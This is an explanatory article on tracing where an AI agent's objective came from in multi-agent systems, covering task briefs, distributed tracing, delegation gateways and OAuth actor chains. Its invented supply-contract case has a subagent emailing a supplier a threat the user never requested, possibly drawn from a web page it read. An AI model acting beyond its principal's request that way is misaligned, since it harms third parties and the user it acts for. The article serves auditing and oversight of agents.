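# Tracing the provenance of objectives across multi-agent execution graphs

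## What it means to trace an agent's objective to its source

Goal provenance is where an objective entered a system of AI agents and how it reached the agent that pursued it. An AI agent here is a language model that works in a loop, reading text, taking an action such as running a web search or sending an email, and reading the result before continuing. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, runs the loop and supplies the tools and memory. An objective is an outcome that the agent's actions aim to bring about. An instruction is text that tells an agent what to do, whoever or whatever wrote it.

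When one person gives instructions to one agent, you can usually find the source of an objective by reading back through the conversation. This is harder when an agent starts other agents and writes their instructions, because those instructions may have no human author. A company whose agent has sent a damaging email still needs to find the source to decide what to fix, since blocking a website won't help if the problem came from a stored note.

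### How one agent starts another

The agent that divides up the work is the orchestrator, and the agents it starts are subagents. Each subagent is usually a separate instance, or running copy, of a model, with its own context (the text the model can read while it works). The orchestrator starts a subagent by calling a tool and including a task brief, the text that tells the subagent what to do. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes engineers at the AI company Anthropic as saying that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The orchestrator therefore writes the subagent's objective as part of the brief.

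A subagent usually receives its brief and little of what led up to it. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, a new subagent starts with a fresh context, and the brief is the only content the orchestrator passes to it. The subagent also gets its own system prompt (standing instructions for that type of agent), descriptions of its tools and, normally, a file of notes about the project. It does not get the orchestrator's conversation with the user, system prompt or tool results. The orchestrator, in turn, receives only the subagent's final message. This design lets a research subagent read dozens of files without filling up the orchestrator's context. The drawback for an investigator is that the subagent usually cannot tell whether a line in its brief came from the user.

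Some subagents receive more than a brief. Anthropic's scaffold can also start a "fork", a subagent that copies the conversation so far. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, copying seems to be the default. Trellis, a third-party add-on for coding agents, reports this in its change log, and a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, advises users to set the amount of copied conversation explicitly in every call. The copying caused a bug in Trellis, whose rules told an agent to wait for any subagents it had started. A subagent could read the orchestrator's calls in the copied conversation, apply the rule to itself and hang, waiting for itself. That instruction was not in the subagent's brief, so reading the brief alone would not have explained the behaviour.

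Systems also differ in who decides to start a subagent. Anthropic lets Claude decide whether to start subagents and how many, and those subagents can start their own, so one request can grow into a tree. Under the stricter rule in OpenAI's *Subagents*, as of May 2026, Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks for them, and by default those subagents cannot start others. Anthropic warns developers that Claude Opus 5 hands work to subagents more readily than earlier models did, which is an example of behaviour that comes from the model rather than from any text in the run.

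### An invented case

Suppose a purchasing manager types one request to an orchestrator: "Renew our supply contract for less than we paid last year." The orchestrator starts three subagents. A collects quotes from competing suppliers, B reads the old contract, and C writes to the current supplier. C's brief includes an instruction to threaten to leave unless the price falls 15 per cent, so C emails that threat. The offended supplier phones the manager, who never mentioned a threat or a percentage and is baffled.

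The instruction could have come from any of four places. The purchasing tool's developer included a line about bargaining hard in the orchestrator's system prompt. One of the web pages A read, an advice column, urged buyers to demand 15 per cent off and be ready to walk away. The scaffold keeps notes between sessions, and one from an earlier renewal records that a different supplier gave way under pressure. Or the orchestrator's model may have produced the instruction unprompted, because its training data included a lot of writing about negotiation.

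Any of these would be the instruction's origin, the point at which it first entered the system. But the instruction contains a threat and a number, which may have different origins. The number might have come from the advice column and the threat from the developer.

A and C never share a context, so the advice column could reach C only if A repeated the advice in its final message and the orchestrator included it in C's brief. Anthropic's scaffold screens a subagent's final message before the orchestrator reads it, checking for imitations of the scaffold's control tags, mentions of permission settings, and lines that mimic a new turn in the conversation. The screen never removes or rewords the text. A plain English sentence about how to haggle would match none of these patterns and would reach the orchestrator unchanged.

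### Four questions about C's brief

The question "Where did C's instruction come from?" can mean at least four things. An investigator may want to know which step started C, whose authority C acted on, which text the orchestrator used to write the brief, or what would have changed if a particular source had been absent.

The orchestrator's tool call started C. This takes seconds to confirm if the scaffold records which call each subagent belongs to. However, it doesn't help distinguish between the four candidates, because it identifies the agent that wrote the brief but not where the brief's content came from.

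Tracing authority leads to a different source, the manager. The manager is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agents act, and C could send email because the manager's account could. In OpenAI's Codex, for example, subagents inherit the limits and approval settings of the user's session, whatever their briefs contain. OpenClaw, another agent system, lets the caller choose which participant's authority a new subagent will carry. Its documentation warns, "Selecting a person does not establish that they requested or approved the work." If the caller chooses nobody, the subagent keeps the original requester's authority, even after other participants have steered the run. So C can have acted with the manager's authority while following an instruction that the manager never gave. The manager and the developer might well disagree about whether that authority covered making a threat.

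To find the text that the brief came from, an investigator compares wording. Suppose the advice column contains "demand 15 per cent or walk away", A's report has nearly the same phrase, and C's brief has a slightly reworded version. Then the orchestrator derived the instruction from the web page.

Suppose engineers rerun the system without that web page. (A real test would need many reruns, because models vary from run to run.) The orchestrator still tells C to threaten the supplier, but for 10 per cent. When the engineers restore the page and delete the developer's line about bargaining hard, the orchestrator tells C to make a polite request. On these facts, the threat depended on the developer's system prompt, although its wording came from the web page, and the number depended on the page. An investigator therefore has to choose an outcome before asking what would have changed it.

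In this version of the case, the four answers are the orchestrator's call, the manager, the web page and the developer's prompt. All four are correct, but each leads to a different repair. A company that traced the objective only by matching words would block the advice column, and its agents would still threaten suppliers to get discounts, though slightly smaller ones.

### Entities, activities and agents

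A vocabulary for such questions existed well before language-model agents did. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, describes how a thing came about in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or an idea. An activity occurs over a period of time and acts upon or with entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. The advice column, A's report and C's brief are entities, while A's search and the writing of the brief are activities. The term "agent" is much broader here than "AI agent" and includes the manager and the developer as well as the orchestrator and A, B and C.

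Links join these items into a graph. An activity uses one entity and generates another, one entity derives from another, and one agent acts on behalf of another. An execution graph is a graph of this general kind that records the steps of a run, with links showing which steps started or gave input to others.

PROV represents authority through delegation, which assigns authority and responsibility to an agent while the party it acts for keeps some responsibility for the outcome. In W3C's example, a student publishes a web page about a university department. It may matter a great deal that the department told the student to publish it, even if it doesn't matter which student did. PROV can also attach a plan to an agent's part in an activity. A plan is an entity that sets out steps intended to achieve some goals, and a task brief fits that definition well.

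Under the PROV standard, a chain of use and generation is necessary for derivation but not sufficient, because the used thing must also have had some influence on the result. For example, a painter may mix a colour while making a picture and never put it on the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the picture, yet nobody would ordinarily call the picture a derivation from that paint. PROV does not specify how to determine whether something had influence. The memory note in the supply case could be like the unused paint. It was in the orchestrator's context when the orchestrator wrote the brief, but it may not have influenced the brief.

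### Nine relations for agent runs

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do and adapts PROV to language-model agents. It defines nine relations and sorts them into four families by the kind of evidence that establishes each one. The examples below apply these definitions to the supply contract.

| Family | Relations | What establishes a link | Example |
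|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural dependence | Use, Generate, Update | The scaffold's own record, in most cases | The scaffold supplied the memory note to the orchestrator |
| Causal dependence | Trigger, Depend-on | Removing or changing the source and rerunning, unless the scaffold starts the step automatically | Without the developer's line, the brief contains no threat |
| Content derivation | Derive | Checking whether one text is a transformation of the other | The brief rewords the advice column |
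| Semantic support | Support, Contradict, Invalidate | Reading the two contents; Invalidate also needs timing and authority | A's quotes are 15 per cent below the current price, which would justify the demand |

The last row deals with justification, which is easily confused with influence. If A's quotes really were 15 per cent lower, they would support the demand even if the orchestrator ignored them and took the number from an advice column. The column may have influenced the email without justifying anything in it.

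Within the causal family, Trigger concerns whether a step happened and Depend-on concerns how it went. The orchestrator's call triggered C, because the scaffold starts a subagent whenever it receives such a call, and the log can record that link directly. One step further back, it is harder to tell whether A's report triggered the orchestrator's decision to make the call. No rule in the scaffold forced the model to act on what it had read, so someone has to infer the link.

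When a model makes a claim from what it learned in training, a document on the same subject in its context can be mistaken for the source. Wang and colleagues use this as a boundary case for derivation. The scaffold supplied the document, so there is a Use link but no Derive link. If the threat originated in the orchestrator's model, the investigator has the same problem, because the record contains several plausible texts but not the true source.

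The nine relations leave out authority. Wang and colleagues considered links for "authorized by" and "responsible for" but excluded both because the works they reviewed express them only indirectly. They call both candidates open. For now, an investigator who wants to cover all four questions in one graph has to take delegation from PROV and the causal relations from Wang and colleagues. That seems workable, since they built their scheme to be compatible with PROV and do not claim that the nine relations are final.

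### Recorded, inferred and self-reported links

Each link also has a label for how it came to exist. Wang and colleagues call a link "instrumented" (recorded) if the scaffold wrote it as the system ran, "inferred" if a person or a model later judged that it holds, and "declared" (self-reported) if the agent asserted it.

Self-reported links are the weakest. If asked why it told C to threaten the supplier, the orchestrator might answer that it was following the developer's prompt. Both that answer and any reasoning the model wrote down at the time are text the model produced, not direct observations of its computation. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a memory note it never mentions.

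Recorded links are much more reliable, but they cover less than one might hope. When the orchestrator wrote C's brief, its context held the developer's system prompt, the manager's request, the memory note and the reports from A and B. The scaffold can accurately record a Use link for each of the five, but the links would look the same if the threat had depended on only one of those texts, or on none. A log can establish that A sent a message and that the orchestrator received it, but not that the brief would have been different without the message, because that is a claim about a run that never took place.

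Neither the order of events nor more detailed logging fills the gap. A's report may have arrived a second before the orchestrator started C, but Wang and colleagues deliberately do not treat succession in time as a relation. Depend-on links are always inferred, however detailed the log, so they advise anyone building an auditable system to log at the level of steps and spend the rest of the budget on the means to rerun it and on careful human annotation.

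A log can rule out possible sources of an objective. In PROV, an entity cannot affect an activity before the activity begins to use it. If the log is complete and shows that the scaffold loaded the memory note only after the orchestrator had written C's brief, the note is ruled out, unless something else had already carried its content into the context. The same check can rule out the web page if A's report never reached the orchestrator, but it cannot rule out the orchestrator's model, because that model wrote the brief.

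## Recording which agent started which

Which step started C is the easiest of the four questions about C's brief to answer. Engineers developed distributed tracing to answer questions like this for websites, where one click can set off work in dozens of programs on different computers. Several makers of agent software now apply it to subagents.

### Traces, spans and parents

A trace is the record of one connected run. It consists of spans, each covering one step, such as a model call or a subagent's whole run. When the run begins, the software generates a long random number, the trace identifier, and puts it on every span. Each span also has its own identifier and a start and end time. Every span except the first records the identifier of its parent, which is usually the span it started inside. To rebuild the run, a program collects the spans that share a trace identifier and attaches each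 one to its parent.

A simplified trace of the supply case might look like this:

| Span | Step | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The orchestrator handles the manager's request | none |
| 2 | Model call: the orchestrator decides to start A and B | 1 |
| 3 | A runs | 1 |
| 4 | A's web search finds the advice column | 3 |
| 5 | B runs | 1 |
| 6 | B opens last year's contract | 5 |
| 7 | Model call: the orchestrator writes C's brief | 1 |
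| 8 | C runs | 1 |
| 9 | C sends the email | 8 |

Following the parent links up from the email leads to C and then to the orchestrator, which is correct. But this path misses span 7, the model call that wrote C's brief, because spans 7 and 8 are siblings. A parent link shows that one step ran inside another, and C didn't run inside the model call that wrote its brief. Similarly, only the order of their timestamps connects A's report to span 7.

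### Passing the identifiers on

A program can keep track of the current span in memory. A subagent that runs as a separate process, perhaps on another computer, cannot read that memory, so the caller has to send it the identifiers. The caller usually sends them in `traceparent`, a single line of text defined by a W3C standard. It contains a version number, the trace identifier (32 hexadecimal digits), the calling span's identifier (16 digits) and two digits of flags, including one for whether the caller is keeping this trace. A companion field, `tracestate`, can carry vendors' own data.

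Suppose C runs in its own process. The scaffold opens a span for the call and sends `traceparent` with the request. `traceparent` contains the trace identifier and that span's identifier, but no description of the task. C's process reuses the trace identifier and records the calling span as the parent of its own first span. Both processes then send their spans to a collector, which can join them even though neither process received the other's spans.

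On the web, the line travels as a request header. Other channels need their own methods, and Anthropic uses an environment variable, a setting that a process receives when it starts. When its agents are set to pass on trace identifiers, they also forward the variable to every shell command they run. If a command starts a program that does its own tracing, the program's spans appear in the right place under the agent's.

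### The OpenTelemetry conventions

An agent can go wrong even when all the requests and database queries that ordinary tracing records succeed. For example, it can pass out-of-date context to a subagent (InfoQ, 2026). The hosting company Cloudflare added agent-level spans to its tracing to expose such faults, according to the same report. Spans like these are useful across different products only if the makers use common names for the steps. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many tracing tools share, has been drafting those names since 2024.

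OpenTelemetry's draft *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* uses `create_agent` for setting up an agent, usually with remote agent services, and `invoke_agent` for putting an agent to work. `execute_tool` covers the use of a tool, and a later version of the page adds `invoke_workflow` for a predefined sequence that may involve several agents. Searching for `create_agent` to find every subagent would probably miss C, because a scaffold that starts subagents locally would normally record an `invoke_agent` span, often inside the `execute_tool` span for the orchestrator's call.

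The workflow span helps trace objectives. If C ran as a fixed step in a workflow, a developer decided in advance that every renewal would include writing to the supplier. If the orchestrator called a tool to start C, the orchestrator's model decided during the run to write to the supplier.

The standard fields record the agent's name, version and model, and optionally a description. A developer might describe C as "writes to suppliers", which would be true whether or not its brief asked for a polite letter. The fields that could hold the instructions are opt-in.

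OpenTelemetry's agent conventions are still provisional, with the status "Development". In June 2026 the project moved them to a separate repository. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) explains that this lets the working group revise them without waiting for the main release cycle. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that the new repository still marked them as Development and had no official release by 21 August. Datadog's monthly summaries up to October don't list them as declared stable either.

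Names in traces change between OpenTelemetry releases, which makes an investigator's search harder. According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider and reorganised how tools record conversations, and version 1.41 added `invoke_workflow` and split `invoke_agent` into local and remote forms. OpenTelemetry's guidance is that tools built on version 1.36 or earlier should not switch to the newer conventions by default. Two products in the same company may therefore record the same kind of step under different names, and a search for one set of names will miss agents recorded under the other.

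Writing the code that emits the spans for each agent framework also takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions and Weaver* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the finished code.

### How existing tools record a subagent

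Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents on Claude, comes closest to what the supply case needs. When an agent starts a subagent, the SDK nests the subagent's model and tool calls under the span for the tool call that started it, so the whole chain appears in one trace. C's email would appear under the call that gave C its brief. Developers have to turn tracing on, and Anthropic says it is in beta and its span names may change.

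Docker Agent, a program for running teams of agents, produces a similar tree. Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing* lists spans for hand-offs to subagents, and the program passes `traceparent` along to keep the run in a single trace. Tracing is also off by default here, and a developer who turns it on without naming a destination for the spans will keep none of them.

GitHub's Copilot SDK links traces across a different boundary, the one between a company's own application and the agent program it runs. The agent's spans can nest under the application's, and when the agent calls a tool that the application provides, the tool's spans can nest under the agent's. In Python, Go and .NET this happens automatically once the developer has set up tracing, but in Node.js the developer has to write the connecting code. If the purchasing tool ran on Node.js and its developer didn't write that code, the manager's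 click and the orchestrator's run would appear as two unrelated traces.

Grafana's product records the links that a span tree leaves out. Grafana Labs' *Instrument agent dependencies and workflows* explains that a developer can attach to each model call a list of the earlier model calls whose output it depends on. The call that wrote C's brief could then list the final calls of both A and B as parents. A second graph records the same kind of link for steps that involve no model, such as looking up a document. These links exist only where the developer's code declares them or an adapter captures them. Without them, the dependency graph shows only unconnected points. A declared dependency shows only that the code passed one call's output to another, which Wang and colleagues would class as a Use link.

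Anthropic has also begun exporting traces from its own platform. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that the feature entered public beta in October 2026 and covers direct calls to Anthropic's models, its SDKs, and its hosted agent service, Managed Agents. Coverage can depend on how a company collects the records. LangChain, which makes the tracing service LangSmith, notes that its wrapper for Managed Agents captures only top-level events, because subagent events go to a separate stream that the wrapper does not yet support. That wrapper would therefore record the orchestrator's activity but not C's.

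### Where the record fails

The most damaging gap for tracing objectives is the text agents read and write, which some tools deliberately leave out. By default, Anthropic's SDK exports timings, model names and tool names but not that text. Docker Agent also omits message content unless the user asks for it. With these defaults, the trace of the supply case could show that C ran for forty seconds and used the email tool, but it would not include the threat or the 15 per cent. The tree would look complete, and an investigator might discover the problem only on opening C's span to read the brief. Some products can export the text. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* describes how organisations that use Claude in Excel, Word and Outlook can send prompts and tool inputs to their own collector.

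Crashes also remove spans. Anthropic's agent program sends its traces in batches, every five seconds by default, and loses the unsent batch if the process is killed. A slow collector can cause losses even on a normal exit. A process also usually sends a span only when the span's step ends, so if the orchestrator crashes after the spans of A and B have been sent, its own long span can be lost. The trace would then show A and B with a parent identifier that matches nothing, so a reader could tell that something is missing.

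A loss at the other end of the tree is harder to notice, because parents do not list their children. If C's process died just after sending the email, spans 8 and 9 could both be lost, and the trace would look as if nobody had written to the supplier. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) describes the same ambiguity on monitoring dashboards, where a quiet system looks identical to one that has stopped reporting. Anthropic's program can leave such a gap without crashing, because by default it keeps working and raises no error when it cannot deliver its telemetry. The best check is a record kept by another system, such as the company's mail server, which would have logged C's email even if the tracing had failed completely.

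Sometimes the recipient gets the parent's identifiers but ignores them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses an incoming `traceparent` in runs started through the SDK, but interactive sessions ignore it and appear as separate traces. Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and outside services, had a similar problem. Greptime describes an agent producing one trace and the tool's server producing another, with nothing to link them. The conventions now cover this case, but the fix works only if both sides pass the identifiers on.

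Queues and shared files cause a similar break. A program that puts a job on a queue can attach `traceparent` to the message, if the developer remembered to include it. An ordinary text file, such as the memory note in the supply case, has no place for it. The orchestrator wrote that note during an earlier renewal, in a different trace, perhaps months ago. Unless the scaffold saved that trace's and span's identifiers with the note, an investigator can trace back only as far as the file and its date.

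Even when every span survives, a tree allows only one parent per span, and the step that wrote C's brief drew on several sources. OpenTelemetry's general format partly solves this with span links, which connect a span to any number of others, including spans in other traces. Span 7 could keep span 1 as its parent and link to spans 3 and 5 and to the old step that wrote the memory note. The resulting graph would show what information was available to the orchestrator. The scaffold has to add these links itself, since ordinary nesting doesn't produce them.

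The trace may also record the wrong person. Anthropic's program labels its events with an identity taken from the credential it uses to call Anthropic. If forty managers share the purchasing tool, all forty appear under the tool's account. Anthropic advises developers to attach the end user's identity to each request, but this would still not show what that manager had authorised.

Finally, busy services often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough to measure average speed, but it may omit the run that went wrong, which an investigator needs. Under OpenTelemetry, tools should supply the operation name as soon as a span starts, because the decision to keep the span may depend on it. A company could therefore choose to keep every run that invokes an agent.

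### How gaps add up

Coverage is the share of a run's steps or links that the system actually recorded, and a high figure can be misleading. Suppose the system records each link with probability 0.95, and failures are independent. To get from C's email to the advice column, an investigator needs four links: from the email to C, from C to the model call that wrote its brief, from that call to A's report, and from the report to A's web search. The chance that all four survive is

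0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

A company that records 95 per cent of links will have a break in about one in five of its four-link paths. A subagent several levels down could easily have a ten-link path, and only 60 per cent of paths that long would be intact. To keep 95 per cent of its four-link paths intact, the company would have to record about 98.7 per cent of links.

Ruling out a source is also hard, because it requires a complete list of candidates. The orchestrator had five texts in its context when it wrote the brief, and the chance that the system recorded all five Use links is 0.95 to the fifth power, or 77 per cent. In the other 23 per cent of runs, the list is missing at least one candidate.

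In practice, link failures are rarely independent, because one crash can destroy a dozen links at once. For a given failure rate per link, this makes the whole path more likely to survive. If each of four links has a 0.95 chance of surviving, the path's chance ranges from 0.80, if no two links ever fail together, to 0.95, if they always do. Independent failures would give about 0.81.

A more serious error is to treat the 95 per cent average as the rate for every link. If the missing 5 per cent are all links through one queue that never passes on `traceparent`, every path through that queue is broken and all other paths are complete. A company should therefore measure coverage separately for each kind of link. A simple test is to compare the number of subagent calls in the orchestrator's transcript with the number of subagent runs in the trace.

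### What to record when a subagent starts

Most of these gaps are cheap to close if the scaffold saves the right information at the moment it starts a subagent, and very hard to close afterwards. At a minimum, it should save:

- the trace identifier, the subagent's span identifier and its parent's
- the identifiers of the model call that wrote the brief and the tool call that delivered it
- the subagent's model and the version of its system prompt
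- the exact brief, and whether the scaffold also copied the orchestrator's conversation
- an identifier for every text in the orchestrator's context at the time and, for memory notes, the step that wrote them
- the end user, and the credential the subagent will act with
- the time of the call and the time the subagent started

The recorded brief has to be the exact text the subagent received. An accurate summary of C's brief, such as "negotiate a lower price with the supplier", would omit both the threat and the wording that matches the advice column.

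Keeping that text risks exposing sensitive information. Docker leaves message content capture off because conversations routinely contain personal data, secrets and internal documents, and a brief can contain anything the orchestrator has read. Telemetry also tends to travel further than people expect. *Where Sensitive Data Hides in OpenTelemetry Pipelines, and How to Find It* (Kröhling, 2026) describes a bank whose tracing software had unintentionally been sending a password to an outside monitoring company. A program had started with the password in its command line, and the software copied the whole command line onto every span.

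Companies can keep the text off the span. Greptime describes storing the full content separately and putting only its address on the span, so that the company can set stricter rules on who reads the content and how long it is kept. The OpenTelemetry specification recommends this for sensitive data. But if a company deletes briefs after 30 days and keeps traces for a year, most of the addresses in its traces will point to deleted text.

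For agents that can send emails or spend money, the briefs seem worth keeping. Without C's brief, the company would have a threatening email but no way to tell whether C had received the instruction or made it up. Briefs are also shorter than full transcripts, which include every document the agents opened. The final messages that subagents send back are also short and worth keeping.

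## Recording on whose authority each agent acts

A complete trace shows that the orchestrator started C, but not who gave C permission to email the supplier. That is obvious when one manager makes one request, but much less so when several people share an orchestrator or agents from different companies work on the same job. To identify who gave permission reliably, a system has to record each delegation of authority as it happens.

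### Why traces leave authority open

Suppose the orchestrator runs in a team chat channel. While it works on the manager's renewal, a colleague in logistics asks it why the same supplier's March delivery was late. The logs label everyone's work with the purchasing tool's shared account. To keep the example small, suppose the orchestrator does all the work itself, in one session and one trace. The logs show six events but none of the text of the emails:

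| Event | Action | One possible assignment | Another possible assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open last year's contract | Manager | Colleague |
| 2 | Search the web | Manager | Manager |
| 3 | Open the delivery records | Colleague | Colleague |
| 4 | Open the supplier's account history | Colleague | Manager |
| 5 | Email the supplier | Manager | Colleague |
| 6 | Email the supplier | Colleague | Manager |

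Both assignments are plausible. The contract sets the price and the delivery date, so either request gives the orchestrator a reason to open it. If event 5 was the threatening email, the company can't tell from these logs whose request the email served. Parent links don't help, because all six events lead up to the same orchestrator span.

An investigator wants to know which events ran under which delegation, but ordinary logs do not record this. They contain the events, the links between them (the execution graph) and each event's attributes, such as its actor, tool and time. In June 2026 two researchers proved that no analysis of these logs can determine which delegation an event ran under.

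The proof takes any E with at least two events, and two delegations, d₁ and d₂. Choose two different subsets of E, called S and S′, neither of them empty or equal to the whole of E. Now define two relations:

- Under R, the events in S belong to d₁ and all the others to d₂.
- Under R′, the events in S′ belong to d₁ and all the others to d₂.

R and R′ differ because S and S′ differ. But the events, links and attributes are the same in both cases, since none of them depends on who authorised what. The logs are therefore identical, and nothing computed from them can show which of the two answers is true.

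In the table, d₁ is the manager's delegation, S is {1, 2, 5} and S′ is {2, 4, 6}. If each person's delegation covers at least one event, there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 possible assignments, and the logs fit all of them equally well.

The proof assumes that no recorded field encodes the delegation. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, so it matters only for systems where the assumption is true or nearly true. Many real logs violate it to some extent. If the manager and the colleague had separate accounts, the user field would distinguish their work. If the logs kept the text of the emails, an investigator could probably match each email to a request. The assumption is most realistic when one person has two similar requests running at once through the same agent and the logs omit message content.

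### Why a session identifier is not enough

A session identifier can fill the missing field only if each session serves exactly one delegation. In the chat channel, one session served two. A single delegation from the manager can also spread over several sessions, for example if C runs in its own process, crashes, restarts and sends a follow-up the next morning. Session identifiers also do not record that C's authority came from the orchestrator's, so an investigator who finds C's session has no recorded path back to the manager.

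A free-text field called "delegation" wouldn't be much better, because any component could fill it in, and a faulty or compromised agent could attribute its actions to somebody else's request.

### Binding each action to a delegation

The researchers' remedy is a gateway, a piece of software between the agents and their tools. When the manager makes a request, the gateway creates a delegation identifier, ties it to the manager's authenticated identity and the time, and attaches it to every tool call made under that delegation. It also translates each tool's commands into a small shared vocabulary (read, write, share and so on), so one search covers the mail server, the document store and every other tool.

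When an agent starts another agent, the gateway can create a new delegation that links to the parent delegation. In the original supply case, the manager's delegation to the orchestrator would be the parent of three others, for A, B and C. C's email would include C's delegation identifier, so an investigator could follow the parent link to the manager even if C's trace had become disconnected from the orchestrator's. The investigator could also follow the links down from the manager's delegation to list everything the agents did under the manager's request.

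If a tool call reaches the gateway without a delegation, the gateway records the delegation as unknown. This is better than a blank field, which could mean either that nobody authorised the call or that the recording failed. It is also better than a guess based on timing, since a later investigator might mistake the guess for a recorded fact.

The gateway doesn't read prompts or message contents. It treats what it observes directly, such as the authenticated user and the tool called, as authoritative, and it treats labels supplied by agents as unverified hints. An employee could still hide a leak by using a tool that bypasses the gateway. Someone could also split the job into eleven small delegations, ten that each read one sensitive document and one that sends the results outside the company. No single delegation would look alarming, but a search by person would find the pattern because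 all eleven would lead back to the same person.

### How much the identifier helps

To measure how well an investigator could do without the identifier, the researchers generated artificial logs for 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. They ran three workflows 3,000 times each: one in which an agent reads from several tools in parallel and combines the results, one in which agents start other agents, and one in which an agent retries failed steps and backtracks. Only 60 to 80 per cent of events had a trace identifier.

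They compared three ways of sorting events into delegations:

- Trace only: group events by trace identifier, or by session if there isn't one.
- Time window: group events that happened close together. The researchers tried windows of 5 seconds, 30 seconds and 2 minutes and reported the best.
- Combined: merge trace and session groups using time, user, agent and tool, which is roughly what security teams do now.

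Ambiguity is the number of different groupings that fit the logs, so 1 is ideal. Recall is the share of a delegation's true events that the method put in its group.

| Workflow | Method | Median ambiguity | Median recall | Recall at the 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | Trace only | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Parallel reads | Time window | 169 | 100% | 79% |
| Parallel reads | Combined | 1,543 | 100% | 100% |
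| Agents starting agents | Trace only | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Agents starting agents | Time window | 10,856 | 100% | 100% |
| Agents starting agents | Combined | 107,718 | 100% | 100% |
| Retries | Trace only | 1 | 4% | 3% |
| Retries | Time window | 130 | 100% | 68% |
| Retries | Combined | 1,107 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers' text attributes the ambiguity of 10,856 to the trace-only method and the recall of 79 per cent to the combined method, but their results table attributes both to the time window. The figures here follow the table because it fits better with the text's remark that each delegation in the workflow with subagents happened to produce one connected trace.

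A method can do well on one measure and still be useless. The trace-only method usually produces a single grouping, but for parallel reads it finds only 6 per cent of a typical delegation's events. The median delegation for these reads was spread over 35 unconnected pieces of the execution graph. The combined method finds nearly all of a delegation's events, but so would putting all the company's events in one group, because recall does not fall when a group includes events from other delegations.

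The workflow in which agents start other agents is the most relevant to tracing subagents, and it provides the weakest evidence against ordinary traces. The trace-only method found every event of the median delegation, but half or fewer of the events for the worst 5 per cent of delegations. The researchers call the good median result a coincidence of their set-up. That's plausible, because a trace can break in many ways, but this experiment doesn't demonstrate it.

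The gateway scored an ambiguity of 1 and a recall of 100 per cent in every workflow. These scores were guaranteed, because the identifier it had attached to each event was the correct answer. They also cover only events that passed through the gateway. About a fifth of tool calls in the simulation bypassed it, so recall over all events would be nearer 80 per cent.

The overhead looks small. In a separate test with real tool calls and about 70,000 events, the identifier and its related fields added 247 bytes to each event, raising the average from 341 to 588. A company that logs a million events a day would store about 247 megabytes more each day. The gateway delayed 95 per cent of calls by less than 0.3 milliseconds, though the researchers expect higher overheads at production scale. Searches were much simpler to write, though they ran no faster. A question that took 6 to 14 steps of matching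 and joining without the identifier took one to three with it.

### How authority travels in a token

A gateway works well inside one company, but when an agent calls a service that another company runs, the call has to include evidence of the agent's authority, usually in an access token. OAuth is the standard that lets you, for example, allow an app to use your calendar without giving it your password. An authorization server issues a token, and the app presents it to the calendar service.

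An agent that passes work on can exchange its token for a new one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones et al., 2020) distinguishes two results, impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, C would get a token that identifies only the manager. The mail server couldn't distinguish C from the manager, and its log would show the manager sending the threat. With delegation, the token would identify both C and the manager. The request for a delegation token has to include one token for the manager and another for C.

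The main contents of C's token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "manager@buyer.example",
  "scope": "email.send",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-C",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` identifies the person on whose behalf the agents act. The outer `act` identifies the current actor, C, and the inner `act` identifies the orchestrator, which acted earlier. A longer chain would have more nested `act` claims, with the earliest actor innermost.

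The mail server may use the manager's identity, the scope and C's identity to decide whether to accept the email. It must ignore the orchestrator's entry, because Jones et al. make earlier actors "informational only". If the authorization server got that entry wrong, C's email would still go through, and the mistake might go unnoticed until an investigator needed the history. The authorization server can also decline to issue a token that names both parties, since the standard leaves that to local policy.

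The standard allows nested actors but gives no common rules for extending or checking the chain over several exchanges. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) proposes such rules. Each workflow has one identifier that never changes, and agents can only add to the chain. An agent joins the chain when it uses its authority to call the next service, not when it receives a token.

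Under this rule, C's chain in the supply case runs from the manager through the orchestrator to C. A does not appear in it, even though the advice column's 15 per cent reached C's brief through A's report. The chain records authority correctly, because A gave C no permission to do anything. But someone using it to find the source of the 15 per cent would never examine A. Prasad and colleagues explicitly leave out general call graphs, the merging of branches and the safety of what agents send one another.

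The proposal also lets a company choose whether each recipient sees the whole chain, a selection of it, or only the current actor. A bank, for example, might not want an outside service to learn which internal agents handled a payment. But an investigator who has only the mail server's copy of the token may then find C in it and no other actor.

### Recording the limits as well as the names

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the `act` entries identify the actors but not the limits each of them set, so an investigator can't tell from the entries what C was allowed to do. The paper proposes adding a signed record for every step. Each record identifies the agent that gave the authority and the agent that received it, with the time and, optionally, the scope and a detailed policy. An agent can't pass on more authority than it has.

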